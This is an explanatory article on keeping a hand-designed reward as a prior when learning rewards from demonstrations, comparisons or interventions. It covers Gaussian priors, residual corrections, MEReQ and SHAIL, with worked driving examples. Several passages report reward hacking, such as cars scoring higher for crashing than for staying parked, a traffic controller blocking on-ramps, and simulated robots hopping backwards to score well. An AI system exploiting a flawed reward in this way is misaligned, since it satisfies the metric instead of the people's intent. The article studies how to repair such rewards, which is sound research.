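# Keeping a hand-designed reward as a prior when learning rewards from demonstrations

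## Hand-written rewards, rewards learned from demonstrations, and priors

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program that drives a car, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number determined by a reward function. An engineer can write this function by hand, which gives a hand-designed reward (some papers call it a proxy reward). Alternatively, a learner can infer the function from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or expert doing the task. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A learner can also combine the two approaches by using the hand-designed reward as its prior, or starting belief, and correcting it with human data.

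### States, actions and returns

Suppose a car must drive to an address five kilometres away. Its *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as its position, its speed and where the other vehicles are. An *action* is what the car does at one moment, such as braking or steering left. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and the sum of those numbers over a trajectory is its *return*. Many papers shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, called the *discount factor*. The agent, here the car, looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

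Suppose the engineer awards one point per 100 metres of progress and subtracts 20 points for a collision. A completed trip earns 50 points, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 25 − 20 = 5. A car that stays parked earns 0, so crashing halfway scores higher than never leaving.

Published rewards have the same flaw. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made this comparison for nine reward functions from the research literature, and seven of them ranked the crash above the parked car. The other two failed a finer test. Raise the penalty in the example to 30 points and the crashed trip comes to −5, so the order is now right, but one successful trip still pays for ten crashes. The car breaks even against staying parked at one collision every three kilometres. Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even distance for all nine rewards, and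 none of them demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards hardly apply.)

For the toy reward to break even at one collision per million kilometres, the collision penalty would have to be ten million points. But with a penalty that large, a car that cannot drive yet may learn that standing still is its best option and never move again. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty in the task definition but training with a smaller one at first and raising it as the driving improves.

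### Why hand-written rewards fail

A hand-written reward can give something the wrong weight or leave it out entirely. If the reward counts progress but not passenger comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently. Optimisation makes omissions worse, because the agent can sacrifice anything the reward leaves out to score higher. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a traffic controller that maximises mean velocity as a stand-in for traffic flow. Vehicles could then block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast for those already on it.

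This is usually called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where bugs or gaps in the learning environment let the agent bypass the task. The boundary is fuzzy, but it matters here because a better reward function mainly helps with flawed rewards, while a simulator bug usually calls for fixing the simulator.

The *true reward* is the reward function that would express what the people concerned want. Nobody observes it directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a hand-designed reward misspecified when the policy that is best under it earns less true return than the best possible policy. This definition concerns behaviour, so a reward with many wrong values is not misspecified if the policy that maximises it also earns the highest possible true return.

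Engineers mostly deal with misspecification by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch how the agent behaves, and edit the reward. Knox and colleagues asked research groups how they had arrived at the rewards in their driving papers, and all eight groups that answered had used some version of this process. It can work, but it may also fit the reward to one algorithm and one test setting, with unknown effects elsewhere.

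Language models now run much of this loop, and the rewards they write typically outscore human-written ones, but the problem remains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of such methods, examined simulated humanoid robots learning to walk and crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine reached at least three quarters of the score under the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training was the cause, the researchers scripted two policies, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was at fault. The only raters were two of the study's authors, but hopping backwards is clearly not the intended way to walk. In another task, a simulated robot successfully scratched a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than three kilonewtons,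 enough to cause severe pain.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Many people who drive well could not write down how they trade speed against safety and comfort. Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example for this reason in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known *features*, measurable properties of behaviour such as distance to the next car, and that only the weights are unknown.

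Inferring a reward, rather than copying the expert's actions, lets a learner handle situations the expert never demonstrated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert's turns doesn't know which way to turn at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has learned that the expert prefers high speed limits and few stop signs can apply that preference to streets it has never seen.

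The version of IRL that most later work builds on comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top f(\tau)\right)}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $f(\tau)$ lists its feature totals (minutes, left turns, miles of motorway), $w$ holds the weights, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The reason for using the exponential is that, of all the distributions over trajectories that reproduce the demonstrators' average feature totals, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it adds no further preference for one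 path over another.

Fitting means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is the average feature totals in the demonstrations minus the average totals under the current model. Suppose a 20-minute route and a 25-minute route lead to the airport, and taxi drivers take the faster one four times out of five, so their average trip lasts 21 minutes. With a weight of zero on minutes, the model makes both routes equally probable, and its average trip lasts 22.5 minutes. The difference is −1.5, so the weight moves below zero and the faster route becomes more probable. Fitting stops when the model's average is also 21 minutes, at a weight of about −0.28 per minute.

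Ziebart and colleagues learned a reward from more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features of the road network. On trips held back from training, their model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance. A hand-written rule that takes the route with the shortest expected travel time reached 72.4%, only 6.4 percentage points less.

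The original formula is only an approximation when the outcomes of actions are random. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles that case properly. Gleave and Toyer (2022) described it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### What the demonstrations leave open

Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. The maximum-entropy formula rules out the zero reward whenever the drivers show a clear preference, but it leaves other ambiguities. For example, if the faster airport route also has fewer turns, a dislike of travel time,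 a dislike of turns, or any suitable mixture of the two would explain the drivers' choices equally well.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, under the standard models of the demonstrator, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. The paper also shows that there is no such guarantee once the environment changes. For example, if a new road opens that is quick but full of turns, rewards that used to favor the same route will favor different ones.

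Demonstrators also make mistakes. The maximum-entropy formula allows for this by giving worse routes some probability, but it is a guess about how people go wrong. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. They found that the inferred reward can be very far off if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor for the demonstrator, or a slightly wrong model of how actions change the state.

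Some situations never appear in the demonstrations. If it never snowed while the taxis were recording, the feature "driving on snow" is zero in every demonstration and on every route the model considers. The gradient for its weight is then also zero, so the weight keeps its initial value, and the learned reward for driving on snow comes entirely from the prior.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

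Bayes' rule makes the role of the starting belief explicit. For a reward function $R$ and demonstrations $D$,

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The *prior* $P(R)$ is the learner's probability for $R$ before it uses any human data. The *likelihood* $P(D \mid R)$ is how probable the demonstrations would be if $R$ were what the demonstrator cared about. The *posterior* $P(R \mid D)$ is the learner's probability for $R$ given the demonstrations. Dividing by $P(D)$ only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

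Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this rule to IRL, arguing that a typical problem has too little information to single out one reward. Their likelihood makes the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ proportional to $\exp(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best expected return available after that action. The parameter $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert. Setting it to zero assumes that the expert acts at random, so the data provide no information about the reward, while a high value assumes that the expert is close to infallible.

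Suppose drivers either care only about travel time or also care about the number of turns, and the prior gives these two candidate rewards probabilities of 80% and 20%. A driver then takes a slower route with fewer turns, a choice with probability 0.2 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second. Multiplying each reward's prior probability by the probability of the choice and rescaling lowers the first reward to 57%. A second such trip lowers it to 31%. If the prior had favored the first reward 99 to 1, it would have taken five such trips for the second to become more probable. *Prior strength* is how much human data it takes to move the learned reward away from the starting point. If the prior gives a reward zero probability, no number of trips can raise it.

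Most IRL algorithms rely on a prior over rewards, even when nobody has written one down. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that peaks at zero. Later work, which Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) survey in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most other IRL algorithms, including maximum-entropy IRL, also amount to a search for the most probable reward under some prior and some likelihood. A prior that peaks at zero amounts to a guess that most things do not matter. An engineer who has written a reward function knows more than that, so the natural step is to move the prior's peak to the hand-designed reward, which researchers do in several ways.

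Ghavamzadeh and colleagues write that a prior, in general, softens the effect of a small data set, so that a few unlucky samples cannot pull the estimate far from the truth. They also report the standard complaint that Bayesian methods need a correct prior, meaning one that gives the truth a nonzero probability.

### Comparisons and interventions

Demonstrations are not the only human data that can correct a reward. In a *preference comparison*, a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. The usual model of such answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write as

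$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))\right)}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$. Equal returns give a coin flip. A lead of one unit gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the better trajectory, and a lead of three gives 95%. This is the maximum-entropy formula again for a world with only two trajectories in it, and the taxi drivers choosing between two airport routes already obeyed it.

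Comparisons can cover situations that demonstrations do not. For example, no taxi driver will demonstrate a crash, but anyone can say that a crash is worse than a parked car. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that learning a whole reward function from comparisons alone usually takes a large and expensive data set. Their method starts from a hand-designed reward and learns only a *correction*, a term added to it.

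In an *intervention*, a person temporarily takes over because the agent is behaving badly. Safety drivers in self-driving cars do this routinely, and California requires companies to report how many miles their cars cover per takeover. An intervention is evidence that something was going wrong just before it, and it also shows what the person did instead. It happens in situations that the agent gets itself into, which an expert driving alone might never enter. But a nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one even if the car drives identically, so the signal also depends on the driver.

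Much of the recent evidence on correcting hand-designed rewards comes from comparisons and interventions, and less comes from full demonstrations. Results from one kind of data may not carry over to another, because each kind covers different situations and has its own typical errors.

The argument for keeping a hand-designed reward as the prior is that much of it is already right, so scarce human data can go towards correcting the rest. The argument against is that the learner inherits the engineer's mistakes and may keep them where data are thin. Seven of nine published driving rewards ranked crashing above staying parked, and any of the seven could have been used as a prior. The choice depends on how much the learner gains from the prior and how many of its mistakes human data can correct.

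## How a hand-designed reward enters the learning

Moving the prior's peak from zero to the engineer's weights changes only one term in the fitting rule. Researchers have also added the hand-designed reward to a learned correction, or encoded it in a policy the agent already follows, in the initial weights of a neural network, or in a ranking of policies. This choice determines which of the engineer's mistakes human data can correct.

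### A Gaussian prior on the weights

Suppose the engineer's reward uses the same features as the learned one and gives them the weights $w_0$. The learner receives $w_0$, $N$ demonstrations and a variance $\sigma^2$, and it returns new weights $w$. The prior for each weight is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the engineer's value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule turns the product of likelihood and prior into a sum:

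$$\log P(w \mid D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w^\top f(\tau_i) - N \log Z(w) - \frac{\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The weights that maximise this sum are the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. To find them, the learner needs the gradient. $Z(w)$ is a sum of exponentials, and differentiating its logarithm gives the average feature totals under the current model, written $\mathbb{E}_w[f]$. With $\bar f_D$ for the average totals in the demonstrations, the gradient is

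$$N\left(\bar f_D - \mathbb{E}_w[f]\right) - \frac{w - w_0}{\sigma^2}$$

The left part is the maximum-entropy gradient from before, multiplied by the number of demonstrations. The right part grows as the weights move away from the engineer's values. At the optimum the two cancel, so

$$w - w_0 = \sigma^2 N \left(\bar f_D - \mathbb{E}_w[f]\right)$$

The correction to each weight is therefore proportional to the mismatch that remains in that feature after fitting. A fit without a prior would remove the mismatch entirely. With the prior, some mismatch must remain to keep the weight away from $w_0$.

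In the airport example, the taxi drivers averaged 21 minutes, and a fit without a prior gave minutes a weight of −0.28. Suppose an engineer had guessed −0.1 and set $\sigma$ to 0.1. After ten trips with that average, the MAP weight is −0.157 and the model's average trip lasts 21.57 minutes. The remaining mismatch is 21 − 21.57 = −0.57, and multiplying it by $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and by the ten trips gives the correction to the engineer's guess, −0.057. This moves the weight about a third of the way from the guess to −0.28, the drivers' apparent preference. After a hundred trips the weight is −0.243, about four fifths of the way, and the mismatch has shrunk to −0.14.

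Under this formula, a feature's absence from the demonstrations is evidence about its weight only if the demonstrators could have chosen it. No possible route involved driving on snow, so the weight for snow stays at $w_0$. If drivers could have taken a toll road but never did, its total in the demonstrations is also zero, but the model gives it some probability, so the mismatch is negative and the weight falls.

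Chelba and Acero (2004), in *Adaptation of Maximum Entropy Capitalizer*, worked out this update for a different problem, restoring capital letters in text. They trained a maximum-entropy model on 20 million words of newspaper text, then centred a Gaussian prior on its weights and refitted it to small samples of broadcast news. With 73,000 words from CNN and NPR, the error rate on held-back text from the same source fell from 2.2% to 1.4%. Their starting weights came from data rather than an engineer, but the mathematics is the same. The prior can also have a separate variance for each feature. An engineer who is sure about the collision penalty but guessed the comfort weight could give the penalty a small variance and the comfort weight a large one. Chelba and Acero raised this possibility but used one shared variance.

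The result looks different if the learner assumes that the expert never errs. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, put a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ directly on the reward of each state. Their likelihood is one if every observed action is optimal and zero otherwise. The MAP estimate then solves

$$\min_r \; \tfrac{1}{2}(r-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r-\mu) \quad \text{subject to the expert's action being optimal in every state}$$

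If $\mu$ is the hand-designed reward, the method changes it as little as possible while making the expert's behaviour optimal. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by a positive constant does not change the solution, so the overall strength of the prior has no effect. A single careless action by the expert counts as much as a habitual one. If the hand-designed reward disagreed with the expert, the solution makes some rejected action tie with the expert's, so an agent trained on it could still pick the rejected action. The method also needs the expert's action in every state, which real demonstrations rarely provide.

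### A fixed reward plus a learned correction

An alternative is to leave the hand-designed reward $r_0$ unchanged and learn a correction $g$, so that the agent maximises $r = r_0 + g$. For linear rewards, with $r_0 = w_0^\top f$ and $g = v^\top f$, penalising the correction by $\lVert v \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ is equivalent to using the Gaussian prior. Substituting $w = w_0 + v$ gives exactly the log-posterior above, so both methods learn the same reward.

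The equivalence holds only if the correction has access to all the features of the original, as Chelba and Acero point out for their own model. If $g$ covers only features that the engineer left out, data cannot change the weights the engineer wrote down. If $g$ also covers the engineer's features, the omitted features have a prior weight of zero.

If $g$ is a flexible function, such as a large neural network, and there is no penalty on the size of its output, then $r_0 + g$ can equal any reward $r$. The correction only has to be $g = r - r_0$. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accordingly write the true reward as the hand-designed reward plus a correction "without loss of generality". Because the sum can equal any reward whatever $r_0$ is, the best achievable fit to the data is the same for every $r_0$, even a nonsensical one, so writing the reward as a sum does not by itself make $r_0$ a prior.

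The prior's remaining influence comes from how the learning runs. Training usually starts with a correction near zero, so after a short run the learned reward is still mostly $r_0$. Designers can also limit $g$. If the agent begins by maximising $r_0$, people judge the resulting behaviour, so $r_0$ also affects the data the learner gets. In situations with no data, a lookup table would leave the correction at its initial value, but a neural network shares weights between situations, so fixing the reward in one can alter it in another.

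Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues limit $g$ selectively. Their data are preference comparisons, not demonstrations. They sort the compared pairs by whether $r_0$ already ranks them as the person does, and then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r_0+g) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right]$$

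where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss for fitting comparisons. If $r_0$ ranked a pair correctly, the penalty discourages changes to either trajectory. If it ranked them wrongly, the penalty applies only to the one the person preferred. Recall the car that earns 5 points for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. A learner could repair this by paying the car to park or by lowering the return of the crash. The loss favours lowering the crash, on the theory that reward hacking mostly comes from rewards that are too generous somewhere.

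That theory can be wrong, for instance if the engineer forgot to reward something good. The penalties therefore shrink with each round of comparisons, so the data can eventually raise rewards too. The penalties apply to a trajectory's total correction, so positive and negative changes within one trajectory can still cancel out and go unpenalized.

### What a bounded correction can repair

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, limit the correction more simply. They start from the same Gaussian prior, centred on $r_0$, and derive a squared penalty on the correction. In practice they drop the penalty and pass the network's output through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

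Three small neural networks compute the correction from the state, the action and the value of $r_0$ there. They train on preference comparisons between 50-step segments of robot behaviour. Most of the comparisons come from a scripted teacher with access to the true reward. After each batch of comparisons, the program updates the networks, recomputes the reward of all stored experience, and trains the robot's policy on the result. The prior reward never changes. It can be hand-written, generated by a language model, or learned by IRL beforehand.

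A bound and a squared penalty are different kinds of prior. The squared penalty penalizes every departure from $r_0$, but enough data can outweigh the penalty for any departure. The bound adds no explicit penalty inside the band and rules out rewards outside it, which in Bayesian terms means giving them a prior probability of zero.

How much this matters depends on the scale of $r_0$. If its largest and smallest values are less than 2 apart, $g$ can cancel $r_0$ to a constant and still have enough range left to add a scaled-down copy of any other bounded reward. The true rewards in these robot tasks go up to 10 per step, but a copy at one hundredth of the size ranks equally long segments identically, although it predicts less decisive answers from the teacher. So in this case a bounded correction can undo any ranking errors, even those of a prior with its sign reversed.

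If $r_0$ scores one action more than 2 points above another, the correction can't reverse their order in the summed reward. Over 50-step segments, it can shift the difference between two returns by almost 100 points, but only by shifting it almost 2 points at every step. It can therefore repair many small errors more easily than one large error at a single step.

Suppose the engineer's car earns 1 point per step of 100 metres and gets no penalty for collisions. A crash halfway through the five-kilometre trip then returns 25 points. Because a collision takes up only one step, the correction can subtract at most 1 point for it, which leaves 24. The correction could still rank parking above crashing by adding 0.6 points for each of 50 steps of standing still. A completed trip would then earn 50 points, parking 30 and crashing 24, which is the right order. But the car would set out even if three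 quarters of its trips ended in a crash. A larger bonus for parking would make the car more careful and also less likely to drive at all.

Cao and colleagues normalise the prior because they recognise that one with far too wide a spread could not be corrected, but their paper gives two different rules for doing so. The rule in the main text subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The one in the appendix only divides by the standard deviation, and only if that exceeds 1. Subtracting the mean does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length. The difference in division matters because the main text's rule also magnifies priors with a standard deviation below 1, which makes them harder to override.

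Neither rule limits rare extreme values. Suppose $r_0$ wrongly deducts 20 points for a harmless event that happens once in a thousand steps, and is otherwise zero. Its standard deviation is 0.63. The appendix's rule leaves the deduction at 20, and the main text's rule increases it to about 32. A correction of at most 1 can offset little of either deduction. According to the appendix, the priors in the robot experiments were already small enough that normalisation changed nothing, so those experiments, including one with a reversed prior, provide little evidence about badly scaled rewards.

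### When the prior is a policy

Sometimes the engineer has a trained agent but no longer has its reward function, or cannot run that function on new data. In *MEREQ*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) handle this case by inferring only the correction to the reward from interventions.

Call the unknown reward behind the existing policy $r_0$, and write the person's reward as $r_0 + v^\top f$, where $f$ lists features on which the person and the policy may disagree. If the person's behaviour during takeovers follows the maximum-entropy formula, the log-likelihood of the recorded segments $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ is

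$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[r_0(\xi_k) + v^\top f(\xi_k) - \log Z_k(v)\right]$$

and its gradient with respect to $v$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(f(\xi_k) - \mathbb{E}_v[f]\right)$$

The value of $r_0$ on the recorded segments does not depend on $v$, so it drops out. But $r_0$ still affects the average $\mathbb{E}_v[f]$, because that average describes an agent that maximises $r_0 + v^\top f$. Chen and colleagues estimate the average by running such an agent in a simulator and counting features. The difficulty is then that they must train the agent on a sum of which they know only one part.

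They solve this with residual Q-learning, an earlier method from several of the same researchers. It assumes that the existing policy $\pi$ is a maximum-entropy policy, one that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such a policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_0(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q_0$ is the expected future reward including the bonus, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Taking logarithms gives

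$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q_0(s,a) - V_0(s)$$

with $V_0(s)$ the value of the state under the best maximum-entropy policy. The policy's probabilities thus reveal how much better one action is than another, even though $r_0$ is unknown.

Let $Q$ and $V$ be the same quantities for the corrected reward, and write $g = v^\top f$ for the correction. Both $Q$ and $Q_0$ equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other removes $r_0$, and what is left is $Q_g = Q - Q_0$, the long-run effect of the correction:

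$$Q_g(s,a) = g(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s') \exp\left(Q_g(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the same for both policies. Every term on the right-hand side is known. The new policy chooses actions in proportion to $\pi(a \mid s) \exp(Q_g(s,a)/\alpha)$. For example, if a driving policy picks the left lane 80% of the time and the right lane 20%, and the correction adds 2 points for the right lane and none for the left, then with $\alpha = 1$ the right lane's probability rises to 65%.

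The complete algorithm, MEReQ, collects takeovers, then alternates between a gradient step on $v$ and a policy update until the gradient is small. It repeats the whole process until the person intervenes less often than a chosen threshold. It can also use the early part of each undisturbed stretch as examples of approved behaviour, because the person chose not to step in. The output is a weight for each listed feature and a new policy. The weights start at zero and have no penalty, so the data determine them as fully as they can. The prior's influence comes from the choice of features. If the existing policy brakes too harshly and nobody listed braking as a feature, the learner can respond only through the features it has.

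The assumption about $\pi$ also matters. Suppose the policy picks the left lane 99.9% of the time because its training discouraged randomness, not because the left lane is much better. The formula then gives a preference of about 6.9 points instead of 1.4, and a correction of 2 points barely changes the behaviour. If $\pi$ gives an action probability zero, no finite correction can raise it.

The same issue arises in a more common technique, used for example when fine-tuning language models, which subtracts a penalty for diverging from an existing policy. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, show that this amounts to adding $\beta \log \pi$ and an equally weighted bonus for randomness to the reward, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.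 If $\pi$ is a maximum-entropy policy with $\alpha = \beta$, the result is the best maximum-entropy policy for $r_0 + g$, as though the hidden reward had been available. Otherwise the penalty still keeps the agent close to the old policy, but it no longer adds the old reward. Wang and colleagues suggest tuning the weights on $\log \pi$ and the randomness bonus separately, because real policies often don't meet this condition.

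### Starting a neural network at the hand-designed reward

Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, trained a neural network to turn a laser scan of a car's surroundings into a cost map, which assigns each spot a cost (a reward with the sign reversed) for driving over it. Their engineers already had a hand-written rule for making such maps, which marks a spot as an obstacle if the laser points there differ too much in height, then widens each obstacle by the size of the vehicle.

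Training had two stages. In the first, the network learned to reproduce the hand-written map, with an error signal for every spot. In the second, it trained on human driving with maximum-entropy IRL. The second-stage gradient for the network's weights $\theta$ is

$$\left(\mu_D - \mathbb{E}[\mu]\right)\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\mu_D$ counts how often the human drivers visited each spot and $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ is the corresponding number under the current reward. Far from any human or planned route both numbers are zero, so those spots produce no error signal of their own. This is why Wulfmeier and colleagues wanted a first stage that covered the whole map. It slightly improved the network's prediction of human driving.

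The second stage has no term that compares the network's output with the hand-written map, so the strength of the prior depends on how long training continues. In a linear model, $k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ from $w_0$ change the weights by about $\eta k N$ times the feature mismatch, as long as the mismatch has not changed much. This is the MAP formula with $\sigma^2 = \eta k$, so stopping early acts like a narrow Gaussian prior. If a linear model is trained to convergence, its starting point no longer affects the weights wherever the data determine them. A neural network may retain parts of the engineer's map, but nobody chooses which parts, and training can remove correct ones along with the mistakes. Wulfmeier and colleagues stopped early, though their stated aim was better generalisation.

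Switching from one training objective to another can also fail outright. Cao and colleagues pre-trained a reward network on demonstrations and then continued with preference comparisons, but the network's gradient fell to almost zero at the switch and learning stalled. That network started from an IRL reward rather than a hand-written one, so the result may not carry over to the driving case. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested, as a next step, a network that learns only the difference between the engineer's map and the drivers' apparent costs, which is again the additive correction.

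### Priors on policies

The hand-designed reward can also guide imitation without ever being corrected. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior*, look for the policy of a mentor whom the learner has watched. They make each policy's log prior probability proportional to its expected return under the hand-designed reward, written $V(\pi)$. The learner then maximises

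$$\sum_{s,a,t} K_{sat} \log \pi^t_{sa} + \alpha V(\pi)$$

where $K_{sat}$ counts how often the mentor took action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and $\pi^t_{sa}$ is the probability that the learner assigns to it. The parameter $\alpha$ is now the prior strength. Maximising over all time steps at once is hard, because each step's value depends on the policy at later steps. So the algorithm optimises one time step while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next, and cycles until the score stops improving. This provably leads to a stationary point, which need not be the best policy overall.

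Within one state, the solution has a simple form as long as no action that the mentor avoided has too high a value:

$$\pi_a = \frac{K_a}{\lambda - B_a}$$

$B_a$ is the discounted value of what follows action $a$, multiplied by $\alpha$ and by how often the policy reaches the state, and $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a mentor took a quiet route three times and a fast one once, and the hand-designed reward gives the fast route an advantage of $B = 2$. Counting alone would give the quiet route a probability of 75%, and the prior lowers this to 63%. With ten times as many observations in the same proportion, the quiet route gets 74%. In a state the mentor never visited, the policy takes whichever action has the highest value under the hand-designed reward. A strong enough prior can give probability to actions the mentor never took, but it can't lower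 the probability of an action the mentor did take to zero.

Syed and Schapire tested this in simulated mazes of 30 by 30 cells, with a goal in one corner and obstacles in 15% of the cells. An optimal policy provided the demonstrations. The learner's prior reward included the goal but none of the obstacles, as if an engineer had forgotten them. Across 50 mazes, the prior brought the learned policy closer to the demonstrator's at every strength they tried, and those strengths spanned three orders of magnitude.

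The researchers compared the value-based prior, which gives equal weight to all policies with equal return, with a Dirichlet prior, which favours one particular set of optimal actions in each state. At some strengths, the Dirichlet prior did better with few demonstrations but worse with many, because it kept biasing the learner towards those actions. The researchers had duplicated every action so that many different policies would be equally good, and they expected the value-based prior to have no advantage without this change. They also measured how far the learner's action probabilities were from the mentor's, not how often the learner hit obstacles.

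The benefit was smaller in two other tests. When the learner also had to estimate how actions change the state, the value-based prior did worse than no prior at first and better only later. The prior still helped when the mentor's return was about 80% of the optimum, though less than with better mentors.

Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards*, turn the trade-off into a constraint. Their method, SHAIL, maximises the hand-designed reward among policies that agree well enough with the demonstrations:

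$$\max_\theta \; V(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, D) \ge L^* - \delta$$

$L(\theta, D)$ is the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions under a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $L^*$ is the highest value that pure imitation can reach. The slack $\delta$ is 0.01 per demonstrated action. If pure imitation typically gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.90, under SHAIL that probability must be at least about 0.891. In a driving task, the reward could favor staying on the road and avoiding collisions, and the demonstrations would add the driver's lane and speed preferences.

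To solve this, SHAIL adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$ and maximises $V(\pi_\theta) + \lambda\,(L(\theta,D) - L^* + \delta)$. It starts with $\lambda = 1$ and raises it until the policy meets the floor. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last value that met the floor and one that may be too low. Among the policies that meet the floor, it keeps the one with the highest hand-designed return. For each $\lambda$, an inner loop alternates between running a simulated episode to improve the return and passing through the demonstrations to improve the agreement. This loop can get stuck in a local optimum, so SHAIL restarts it from several random policies.

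For a fixed $\lambda$, this is the value-based prior with $\alpha = 1/\lambda$. Syed and Schapire leave $\alpha$ to the user and offer no principled way to choose it, whereas SHAIL searches for a value of $\lambda$ that meets the floor. If the hand-designed reward contradicts the demonstrations, the search raises $\lambda$, which reduces the reward's influence. With $\alpha$ fixed, the reward's influence fades as the counts grow, but SHAIL's slack per action stays constant, so the reward retains a small influence however many demonstrations there are. Judah and colleagues also designed SHAIL for large problems, which the cycling algorithm cannot handle because it treats every state separately.

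Both methods return a policy and leave the engineer's reward unchanged. The policy is enough if the agent only has to act where it learned. If a new road opens, though, the agent has only the engineer's original reward to plan with, and its mistakes haven't been corrected.

| Method | Data | What stays fixed | What the data can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior on weights | Demonstrations | The features, the prior's centre and its variance | Any weight whose feature differs between possible trajectories, given enough data |
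| Smallest change that makes the expert optimal | The expert's action in every state | The assumption that the expert never errs | Every disagreement with the expert, whatever the prior strength |
| Correction with selective, fading penalties | Preference comparisons | The hand-designed term of the sum | At first mainly rewards that are too high, later others too |
| Correction bounded by a tanh | Preference comparisons | The hand-designed term and the limit of ±1 per step | Any ranking error if the prior's range is below 2, otherwise only small errors |
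| Correction to an existing policy (MEReQ) | Interventions | The old policy and the list of features | The weights of the listed features |
| Network initialisation | Demonstrations | Nothing from the hand-written map once the second stage begins | Potentially all of it, including the correct parts |
| Value-based prior | Demonstrations | The hand-designed reward and $\alpha$ | The policy, increasingly as data accumulate, but not the reward |
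| SHAIL | Demonstrations | The hand-designed reward and the slack per action | The policy wherever the floor on agreement requires it, but not the reward |

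## Bias and variance: how much weight the prior should get

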